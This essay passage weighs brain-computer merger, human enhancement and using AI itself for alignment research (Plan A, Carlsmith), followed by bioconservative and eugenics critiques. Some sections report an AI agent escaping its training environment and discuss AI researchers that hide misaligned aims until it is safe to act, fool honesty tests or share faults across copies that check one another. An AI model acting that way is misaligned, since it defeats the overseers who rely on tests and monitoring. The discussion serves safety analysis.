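The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might die in the process without anyone realising. She gives two ways this could happen in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. If microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave what philosophers call a zombie, which resembles the original person but experiences nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, the person who remains after too many changes may be someone else.

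The second danger depends on what a person is. People can't survive a move to another material if they are essentially their bodies and brains, but perhaps they can if they are essentially their memories and mental organisation. Kurzweil and many other supporters of merger hold a version of the latter view called patternism, in which a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts for years although the molecules change every millisecond.

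Schneider tests patternism on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanning tube and still ill. Patternism implies that he and the android are both Jake, yet they are plainly two people with separate futures. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough to be Jake. The real Jake must also follow a continuous path through space and time, and only the man in the tube does that.

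A gradual merger avoids this difficulty, since there is never a second Jake. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended gradual uploading by imagining that surgeons replace one percent of a brain each month with chips that do exactly the same work. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills the patient, so the same person should still be there after 100 months.

But small steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough of them does. Futurism quotes Schneider's warning that people could add chips to their brains, "but there will be a point at which you end your life". The case for a gradual merger is also weaker than the case for Chalmers's patient, because the patient's chips leave the mind working just as it did before, while a merger is meant to make it work very differently.

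Other people may not mind whether they would survive the merger. Schneider points out that someone who thinks the self is an illusion could still want a superintelligent successor. Survival is also a separate question from safety, because a person's values might change even if they survived, or carry over to a successor who was a new person.

### Keeping up with AI that has no human part

Musk argues for implants largely because they would speed up communication. According to Fortune (2024), he says AI will get "bored" waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits per second when it can manage terabits, and he compares this to "talking to a tree." Buterin expects interfaces to cut the time an exchange between person and machine takes from seconds to milliseconds.

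But a faster connection doesn't make the person think faster. Imagine a project that takes 100 decisions, one after another. The AI needs a tenth of a second for each. A person needs one second to consider a decision and, without an implant, another second to communicate it.

| Who decides | Time for the project | Decisions the person considers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 seconds | None |
| AI and a person without an implant | 210 seconds | 100 |
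| AI and a person with a perfect implant | 110 seconds | 100 |
| AI and a person with a perfect implant, who considers one decision | 11 seconds | 1 |

The perfect implant nearly halves the time, but the pair still takes 11 times as long as the AI alone. The person can catch up only by leaving 99 of the 100 decisions to the machine. Companies and armies in close competition would have a strong reason to hand over those decisions. Slower teams might still win if human judgement improved their decisions, as teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone at chess. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

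Emulated people would have a better chance, because programmers could speed up the human part as well. The programmers would still have to keep the structure that makes it human, while the designers of a pure AI could discard anything that slowed it down.

### Merger with and without a halt

A merger therefore has much better prospects if something restrains pure AI. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his plan came from people worried about AI safety. They said his technologies would be fine if humanity had half a century, but AI might match people in three years and reach superintelligence three years after that.

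In *d/acc*, Buterin responds by proposing legal liability for the harm AI does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops working unless three international bodies sign a permit every week. The permit would cover all the machines or none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favourite. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Even so, an emergency pause of this length would probably be far too short to complete a merger.

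Buterin has also considered a policy closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for biomedicine. He wondered whether this might be more popular than licensing a few developers. In nine small online polls, he had asked whether people would rather let a single group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone, and a majority chose the delay every time.

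Other supporters of merger want less restraint, or none. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In court in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay predicting an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion.

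Pearce doesn't call for a halt because he doubts that software can become a rival mind. He thinks that people who distrusted a computer could switch it off, and that the greatest danger is still men waging war on one another, now with AI as a weapon. But an AI system doesn't need conscious experience to escape human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment.

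Altman has moved somewhat towards restraint. In 2017 he wrote that the development of AI "probably cannot be stopped", although he wanted countries to coordinate. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman says the limits can rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

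This would give enhancement a role without halting AI development, since more capable people could safely have more capable AI. Much would depend on how regulators measured human capability. If they counted what people can do with AI's help, every improvement in AI would raise the limit on AI. The limit would rise more slowly if they counted only what people can do unaided, because it would then depend on better safety methods or on improvements in people themselves. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

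## The case for using AI itself, with enhancement in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expects companies that race to superintelligence to lose control of it. But he wants governments to have AI do the alignment research rather than wait for enhanced people. They would slow AI down and hold it for several years at about the level of the best human experts while it did this work. He told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly finish in a few years.

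### How Plan A would work

Kokotajlo and five colleagues published this proposal, Plan A, in July 2026 as part of the scenario *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. One of the six, Ryan Greenblatt, had already used the name in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranks five plans by the political will they require. Plan A requires the most and allows about ten years for safety work.

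Plan A starts with an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes it plainly in *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. Companies publish how they train their systems, so that outsiders can look for mistakes and no company gets far ahead. The ceiling rises in the early 2030s and stops in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts.

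Kokotajlo expects alignment research to happen in two stages. In the first, researchers would change how they train the systems, see how the behaviour changes, and study what happens inside them. He thinks a few years of this could produce AI that is honest in every situation anyone has tested, though nobody could guarantee its honesty in a new one. In the second stage, vast numbers of these systems would look for designs whose good behaviour people could explain or even prove. In the scenario, the systems succeed by 2040. If they failed, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

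Plan A's supporters accept that it is risky. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt it, and the six authors give only a 5 to 20 percent chance that they will adopt anything like it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, is more optimistic about a well-run version, giving a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments follow the plan well for ten years, 50 percent if they only cap computing power for ten years, and 20 percent if they don't slow down. These are guesses, but they show where the team expects the benefit to come from. Both slowdowns last ten years, so the 45-point difference between them comes from what researchers do in that time.

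The same essay explains why a longer pause isn't always better. If researchers had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they might have spent years studying systems that nobody went on to build. A company in a race won't adopt a safer design that needs ten times as much computing power, but under an agreement, governments can require every company to adopt it. And alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, and only AI could do that much research in a decade.

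### The argument with supporters of a full halt

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, but this coalition would stop dangerous advances in AI by restricting both research and the scale of training. When MIRI presented the draft on LessWrong in November 2025, Thomas Larsen, Plan A's first listed author (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*), objected that it would badly slow alignment research. He argued that researchers need capable AI assistants, capable systems to experiment on, computing power and money, as well as time.

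A supporter of the agreement replied that the international body could make exceptions. If safety researchers needed more computing power for certain experiments, independent experts could confirm the need and the body could build them a data centre. Another supporter listed the points on which the two sides differed, including whether AI can do the hard parts of safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. People who favour the halt tend to think it can't. Larsen thought it plausibly could but wasn't confident, and preferred Plan A mainly because a halt seemed unlikely to last for decades. In Larsen's view, only someone who was very sure that present alignment methods would fail should give up Plan A.

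The two sides were fairly close. The second supporter described a full halt as all of Plan A plus two or three more steps. Larsen pointed out that once the international body began to approve new AI systems, the world would be back in Plan A. Larsen was also "very sympathetic" to pausing until brain emulation or enhancement was ready, and said Plan A could turn to enhancement if AI failed to do the research.

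The scenario published the following July includes little preparation for this. One reader asked why it left out technologies such as brain implants, which might raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations. One of its writers answered that they didn't expect implants to do that, and would probably have written a different scenario if they did. But enhancement is slow, so governments that want it in reserve would have to start at the beginning, while they still hope not to need it. *AI for AI safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suggests that AI could help with enhancement too.

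Kokotajlo says that people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail in its first stage, with officials approving systems that only seem honest before anyone has honest AI systems to do the research. He accepts that this could happen, because a system with the wrong aims might understand its situation well enough to hide them until it was safe to act. The second stage couldn't correct this mistake, since the dishonest systems would be doing the research. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a full halt if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A.

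### Three routes to a safe superintelligence

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a more general case for relying on AI. He compares three routes to a safe superintelligence. In the first, unaided humans work out how to build it. In the second, they first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a safe AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at every mental task in alignment research. The third relies on "enhanced human labor", which could come from brain emulation or other forms of enhancement.

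He argues that the AI route is always at least as promising as relying on unaided humans. Building a safe AI researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. People might also be able to build safe AI researchers but not a safe superintelligence, and the AI researchers could then help them build one. Companies already expect to reach superintelligence this way, with AI taking over more and more of the work of improving AI.

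Both of these routes might fail. Carlsmith thinks humanity would then have to give up superintelligence or turn to enhancement. Enhanced people might have human-like values by default, whereas developers would have to at least partly succeed in giving such values to an AI that does research. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would require holding AI back for too long.

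In a footnote, Carlsmith asks why enhanced people would solve alignment if even a safe AI researcher could not. The answer is easy if the trouble is that nobody can make an AI researcher safe, because enhanced people would start with better motives. But if developers had trustworthy AI researchers as good as the best humans, and these failed after the equivalent of a thousand years of work, better motives would not help. To succeed, enhanced people would have to be cleverer than any existing human, in a way that more time and more researchers could not make up for.

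Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want people like that, so they have an answer to Carlsmith. But developers could also make their trustworthy AI a little smarter than the best humans. The choice would then depend on whether people or machines were more likely to keep their good motives as they got smarter.

### AI researchers and enhanced people compared

| | AI researchers | Enhanced people |
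|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps 100 times human speed | About human speed, unless they are emulations |
| Number | Up to a billion in Kokotajlo's example | Few at first |
| Testing | Developers can repeat a test exactly, alter the system and try again | Law and ethics limit the tests, but each person has a record of conduct |
| Similarity to us | Learned human concepts, with uncertain motives | Human brains and upbringing, less familiar after larger changes |
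| Grounds for trust | Results of tests and study of the system's workings | Long experience of judging human character |

A thousand enhanced people working for 30 years would do 30,000 person-years of research. A billion AI researchers at a hundred times human speed would do as much in about ten seconds. But often one question can't be asked until another has been answered. If the work would take a person 30 years of successive steps, an AI at that speed would need almost four months, and longer if it has to wait for experiments.

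A billion copies of one system may also share the same faults. Suppose that each of 100 enhanced researchers has a 1 percent chance of wanting to misuse the project. On average one of them will, and the other 99 may notice. If developers instead run 100 copies of an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of having the wrong aims, there is a 1 percent chance that every copy has them, including the copies checking the others' work, and a 99 percent chance that none do. The average number of bad researchers is the same in both cases, but the AI team is far more likely to be entirely bad.

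Plan A reduces this danger by using systems from several companies and countries, though systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Enhanced people have a milder version of the problem, since a single clinic might alter them all in the same way.

Developers can test an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person, but good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. An outside review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, raises a further worry about the plan's reliance on detecting lies. An AI might sincerely but mistakenly believe that it shares human aims, and even a perfect lie detector would pass it. Enhanced people could also deceive themselves about their motives, but those motives would be familiar to other people.

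A LessWrong commenter preferred the AI companies' plan of handing alignment research to AI. The best reply is that both plans leave the problem to a more intelligent successor, but only enhancement starts from motives that people already know. That advantage is large for a modest enhancement, but it shrinks as enhancement takes people further from the human range or as developers learn to shape an AI's motives.

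### What AI's proofs show about hard thinking

AI's achievements in 2026 leave little doubt that machines can do some of the hardest thinking there is. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

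Less than two weeks later, a Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the answer was five pages long, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

AI has also shown what many agents working quickly can do. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, a combined century of continuous work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which would mean the agents had a valuable hint. OpenAI denies having seen that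 work.

These results weaken one argument for enhancement. If alignment needs better thinking than today's best researchers can manage, enhanced people are no longer the only plausible source of it, and AI is available now. But the results also make Plan A harder to carry out. The plan would pause AI when it matches the best human experts, and AI has already solved mathematical problems that they had failed to solve. A system could far exceed human experts in one field before it matched them in another, so governments would have to decide which abilities should trigger the pause.

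### When no proof checker can grade the answer

People could accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because it came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the earlier example of 1,000 alignment proposals, good reviewers let through 95 unsound ones. A checker as strict as Lean would let through none, no matter how many bad proposals an AI produced or how convincing they looked.

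The checker also lets researchers accept an AI's result when it contradicts what they expected. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the fastest way to multiply large grids of numbers, described by Andreas Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, whereas many researchers had expected about 4. They can accept the result because Lean has checked the exponent (9/4). If an AI told alignment researchers that they were wrong about something equally basic, they might have no comparable way to check.

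Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work improves a number anyone can read, such as a test score. Most science is harder to judge, but people can check it with experiments and mathematical proofs, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by "just thinking about it", as in philosophy. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance but doesn't belong in this last group, because physicists could test its predictions.

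Some of the alignment problem might become mathematics, and Kokotajlo hopes that AI researchers will eventually prove that certain systems behave well. Lean, a proof checker, could then verify the proofs, but it can't check whether a theorem means what people hope it means. Nobody has an agreed formula for an AI that pursues what humanity would want, whereas mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis states. Finding such a formula would itself be conceptual research.

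Readers who discussed *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong thought even ordinary experiments depend on this kind of thinking. One reader had found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling molecules. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two numbers, and the reader thought one of them rested on a false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests such an explanation, scientists can usually test it.

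The reader replied that this works only when the AI finds something. A researcher who asks whether a paper is missing an important idea can usually check any idea the AI supplies, but has nothing to check if the AI says that nothing is missing. A developer deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence would need the AI to answer that nothing is missing.

When nobody can check an answer, people have to rely on whoever gives it. This favours enhanced researchers over AI, because their motives are more familiar. But other people would find their reasoning just as hard to evaluate, and they could be wrong even with good motives. Carlsmith would therefore start by using AI for the alignment research that people can test, including research on better ways to evaluate the research they can't. Enhanced people could use those methods too, so developing them would be worthwhile even if governments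 later turned to enhancement.

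## Arguments that enhancement is wrong too

Supporters of enhancement, merger and controlled development mostly think superintelligence would be worth having if people could get it safely. Bioconservatives and some critics on the left doubt this, and they object to radically changing people for many of the same reasons. The best-known bioconservative texts appeared between 1997 and 2010 and are mostly about cloning, genes and drugs. But anyone who accepts their arguments has little reason to favor waiting for enhanced people to build superintelligence, because the enhancement would be objectionable too.

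### Disgust, freedom and gratitude

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, published *The Wisdom of Repugnance* in 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. He pointed out that people are horrified by father-daughter incest, even with consent, although no reason they can give seems to match their horror. He thought disgust at human cloning might be wise in the same way, but admitted that disgust is not an argument and that people have got over some past disgusts. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that societies have often felt disgust at minorities who had done nothing wrong. Disgust may be a good reason to stop and think, but people need some other way to decide which disgusts to trust.

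Kass's argument from dignity is harder to dismiss. When people improve by study or practice, they take part in the change and understand it. A drug changes them without their effort, so they may come to see their achievements as things that happened to them. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that solved everyone's problems would be worse, because people would contribute nothing. But nobody earns the brain they are born with. A child with altered genes would still have to learn mathematics, and could be as proud of learning it as any other gifted child.

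The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with freedom. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that a child can dispute her parents' plans for her and eventually reject them, but can't dispute a genome they chose. She may therefore find it hard to see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since doctors can assume that the child would have agreed.

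Supporters of enhancement reply that no child chooses her genes, and that intelligence is useful in almost any life she might want. Habermas could accept both points and still object that enhanced genes, unlike those she would get by chance, reflect her parents' plans for her. His worry is more serious for the enhancement-first position than for ordinary parents, because the children would exist partly to do a particular job. A girl who knew that adults had chosen her genes in the hope that she would save humanity from AI might not feel free to become a dancer. Her parents could assure her that she was free to do so, and a large programme would not need every child to take part. The objection doesn't apply to adults who volunteer for treatment, so it is a reason to prefer methods that work on adults.

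Michael Sandel objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he says parents should accept their children as gifts, and he sees the wish to design them as part of a drive to master nature. He also warns that if parents could choose a child's traits, other people might blame them for the result. Talented people might stop thinking of themselves as lucky, and so feel less obliged to share what they earn.

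According to *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026), the pressure on parents has already begun. In autumn 2025 the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Parents who would rather leave their child's intelligence to chance now have to choose to, and may wonder whether they have done enough.

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel that people can seek mastery as a means to something good without valuing it for itself. Preventing AI from killing everyone is about as good a reason to seek it as anyone could have. Sandel's argument is more persuasive against what many supporters hope for afterwards, which is that people will go on redesigning themselves and the rest of nature without limit.

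The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement would undermine equality. He argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, a combination of reason, emotion, moral choice and other traits that he called Factor X. If engineers altered Factor X in some people, those people might claim more rights than the rest. One reply is that rights have never depended on equal ability. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over anyone else. But Newton was one man who needed ordinary people, and a large group with a much greater advantage might not need them.

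### Agar's fears, and Hughes's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Agar developed this worry in *Humanity's End* (2010). Six years earlier, in *Liberal Eugenics*, he had defended enhancement as long as it gave children more choices. As Bronstein explains in *Book review* (2010), Agar now distinguished moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the range of the best unaltered humans, from radical enhancement, which takes them beyond it. He rejected radical enhancement because it might create posthumans, beings too different from us to count as human.

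Agar thinks that art, friendship and even morality are valuable to people because of the kind of creature people are, and that nobody has shown that posthumans would care about them. Bostrom, however, expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein shares Agar's doubts, noting that chimpanzees take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair but few humans do. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* also defends human life as it is. Visitors to Pompeii can still recognise themselves in its graffiti, election posters and "beware of the dog" sign, and the essay argues that keeping this connection should matter as much as preventing humanity's destruction.

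Agar also thinks posthumans would be dangerous to everyone else. They might be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, which have no say in how people treat them. Someone who expected to live for a thousand years would have more to lose in a risky medical trial than someone with thirty years left, and might think it reasonable to experiment on the short-lived. Even kind posthumans might restrict people's freedom for reasons people couldn't understand. The poor couldn't choose to become posthuman, since many of them can't even get protection from malaria. Agar therefore wants supporters of radical enhancement to show that a good outcome is very probable, not merely possible.

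People of von Neumann's ability, whom Wei Dai wanted to produce, would be at the top of Agar's moderate range. Benson-Tilsen's target, an IQ of 205, is probably beyond it. But a few thousand people at that level would still grow old and depend on others for food, laboratories and money. They would be more like a very powerful profession than like Agar's posthumans. His fears apply more to what might follow if they or their successors kept enhancing intelligence.

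In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom answers that some things may be good for humans even though people could enjoy them only by becoming posthuman. A small child can't appreciate most of what adults enjoy, but still has reason to grow up. Agar objected that posthumans' superior intellect gives people no reason to adopt posthumans' values, just as dogs' superior sense of smell gives people no reason to adopt dogs' values. Bostrom agreed that posthumans could be wrong about what is valuable, but he was claiming only that a value could be rooted in human nature and still be out of humans' reach. If he is right, people may have a reason to want to become posthuman, but those who remained human would be in as much danger as before.

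The sociologist James Hughes, another of Agar's targets in the book, now thinks Agar described a real danger but blamed the wrong beings for it. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) argues that no sharp line separates humans from posthumans. Eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what human bodies can do without creating a rival species. A woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes, loves her family and grieves. Enhanced people will also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines would arrive all at once, from profit-seeking companies that do not understand what they are making.

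Hughes therefore proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines". Governments would examine the values and behaviour of any machine mind with interests of its own, and extend its legal rights as it earned trust. He has argued for more than thirty years that rights should depend on consciousness, not species. But he thinks admitting new members to the moral community doesn't oblige the existing members to let themselves be killed or ruled.

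Hughes's examples of enhancement mostly restore a lost ability or help people stay healthy, and millions of people already use them. A crash programme to produce researchers beyond Einstein would be much less gradual, and far fewer people would share in it. His defence only partly covers such a programme. The researchers would still have had parents, a childhood and a human body, unlike any machine, but their abilities could set them apart from other people much faster than eyeglasses did.

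### Humanity without *Homo sapiens*

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argues in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers about extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* while concealing their hope that posthumans will take over from the human species. The argument depends on what "human extinction" means.

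*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes several senses of the term. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if the species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
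| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing replaces them | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unconscious AI kills everyone and fills the world with paperclips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscious, happy posthumans take over, and the last humans die out | Yes | No | No |
| Posthumans and humans live side by side | No | No | No |

Torres thinks that many people who warn about extinction from AI would be content with the third case. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) points out that two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the same ambiguity, adds that what people mean by humanity depends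 on what they value about it. Someone who values consciousness and kindness may be happy with successors that will not satisfy someone who loves this particular species.

Torres's own ethics makes the third case hard to condemn outright. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On this view, the end of the species would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. It seems to follow that it would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have posthuman children either. Torres also says people should value the species as an end in itself, which is hard to reconcile with this view. An objection more consistent with it is that the replacement would not be free or harmless.

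In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres calls the hope of creating posthumans while keeping ordinary humans too "totally implausible". Torres argues that in a world run by posthumans, nobody would have a reason to keep ordinary people, because they would contribute nothing and consume resources that posthumans could use for other things.

But people care for elderly parents and maintain national parks without expecting a profit, though they have also driven many species to extinction. The outcome would depend on whether posthumans kept the kinder human motives, which repeated upgrades might damage, as they might in a merger. Torres's prediction is too confident, but supporters of a posthuman future can't assume that it will be kind.

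### What Yudkowsky said, and where

Torres cites three recorded conversations to show what Yudkowsky really wants. In one, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the replacement would not be better. Torres dates this to late 2024, which matches Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a discussion of whether AI threatens humanity. The remark fits Torres's account of normative extinction almost exactly.

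Daniel Faggella interviews people about what should come after humanity. Yudkowsky told him that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". The remark probably comes from *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview subtitled "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway", which The Trajectory released on 24 January 2025. By Torres's own account, Yudkowsky insisted that humanity does not face this choice.

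Torres often uses evidence of this kind. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, observes that Torres's main argument for calling them dangerous is their members' fondness for wild thought experiments. Answering a hypothetical question is very different from planning to act on the answer, but it does reveal what a person values most. People deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky's judgement about when to build superintelligence might reasonably want to know that.

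The longest quotation comes from a question-and-answer session in early 2023 with Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, hosts of a cryptocurrency podcast. Adams asked how humanity might still be alive and coexisting with superintelligence in a hundred years. Yudkowsky predicted that in such a future somebody would have solved alignment and the superintelligences would be "quite nice" to people. Torres's quotation starts just after this prediction.

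Yudkowsky then wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children if parents could have "transhuman" ones, and compared an ordinary child to a severely disabled one in language that Torres calls deeply offensive. He imagined beings of light living in computers powered by the Sun, and said that people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park. He was suggesting how people might preserve a planet they loved instead of using it for raw material, though the quotation sounds like a threat out of context. He wanted to maintain the Sun so that the park would last. He also saw a case for letting anyone now alive choose eternal youth with no changes to their brain.

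Torres's quotation leaves out Yudkowsky's comment that some of his friends strongly disagree with him about this. Torres also says everyone in the AI safety camp has always fought for the vision. Yudkowsky first said something similar, but corrected himself in the next sentence, saying it was maybe not literally everyone.

Yudkowsky wasn't proposing to kill anyone. But Torres is right that if parents had only transhuman children, *Homo sapiens* would have no new members and might eventually disappear. Many readers of a book about preventing extinction would be surprised to learn that one of its authors found this appealing.

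"We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday", Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also say that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and that killing people who stand in the way of a vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves. A future locked into the values of the present century sounds "outright dystopian" to them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that he and Soares both "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures".

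So it is misleading to say that they conceal their hopes, although they leave those hopes out of the book's main argument, and far fewer people probably read the website than the bestseller. The website is also ambiguous in the way Torres complains about. It describes a hoped-for time when "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside alien civilisations, and the words in brackets would cover a world with no *Homo sapiens*. Whether they are sincere about building superintelligence later is a separate question.

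Torres would ban superintelligence permanently, partly because of an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In Yampolskiy's view, a superintelligence would keep rewriting itself, so keeping it safe would require a "perpetual safety device", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The argument works if every new version is equally risky. With a 1 percent risk each time, the chance of 500 safe versions in a row is less than 1 percent. But if the risk started at 1 percent and halved with each version, the total would never reach 2 percent. No known law rules out falling risk the way physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown how to make the risk fall.

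### The eugenics charge

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls the plan to replace humans with posthumans "digital eugenics", a term borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. Torres argues that supporters of twentieth-century eugenics favoured certain groups within the human species, while the new version would replace the whole species. One of Torres's examples is the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked him in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

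The word "eugenics" has such force because of what governments did in its name. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Parents who choose between their own embryos aren't coercing anyone, and Agar called this kind of choice "liberal eugenics" to mark the difference. But like the older kind, the enhancement-first position seeks to produce a certain kind of person for a public purpose. If governments paid for the programme, officials would have to decide which traits humanity needed. Supporters can insist that taking part must be voluntary, but they would have to be strict about it, because a government that believed human survival was at stake would be tempted to pressure parents.

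Disability-rights critics object even to voluntary selection. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that when parents reject an embryo or fetus because of a disability, they let one trait stand for the whole person and suggest to people with the disability that it would be better if they had not been born. A common reply is that pregnant women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and nobody thinks this insults people who have it. But folic acid protects a child the woman is already expecting, whereas selection means having one child instead of another. The reply therefore works better for gene editing or treatment than for embryo selection.

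Selection for intelligence would often mean passing over embryos with no disability. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents ought to choose the child they expect to have the best life, and that this includes selecting for intelligence. Yudkowsky's comparison in the 2023 session went further by treating ordinary children as if they were disabled. If many parents came to think this way, Asch's objection would apply to nearly everyone. Supporters of enhancement don't have to agree with Yudkowsky. People can accept that hospitals need surgeons with steady hands without thinking less of those whose hands shake. Similarly, supporters can hold that researchers might need exceptional minds without thinking that an average mind makes a life worse.

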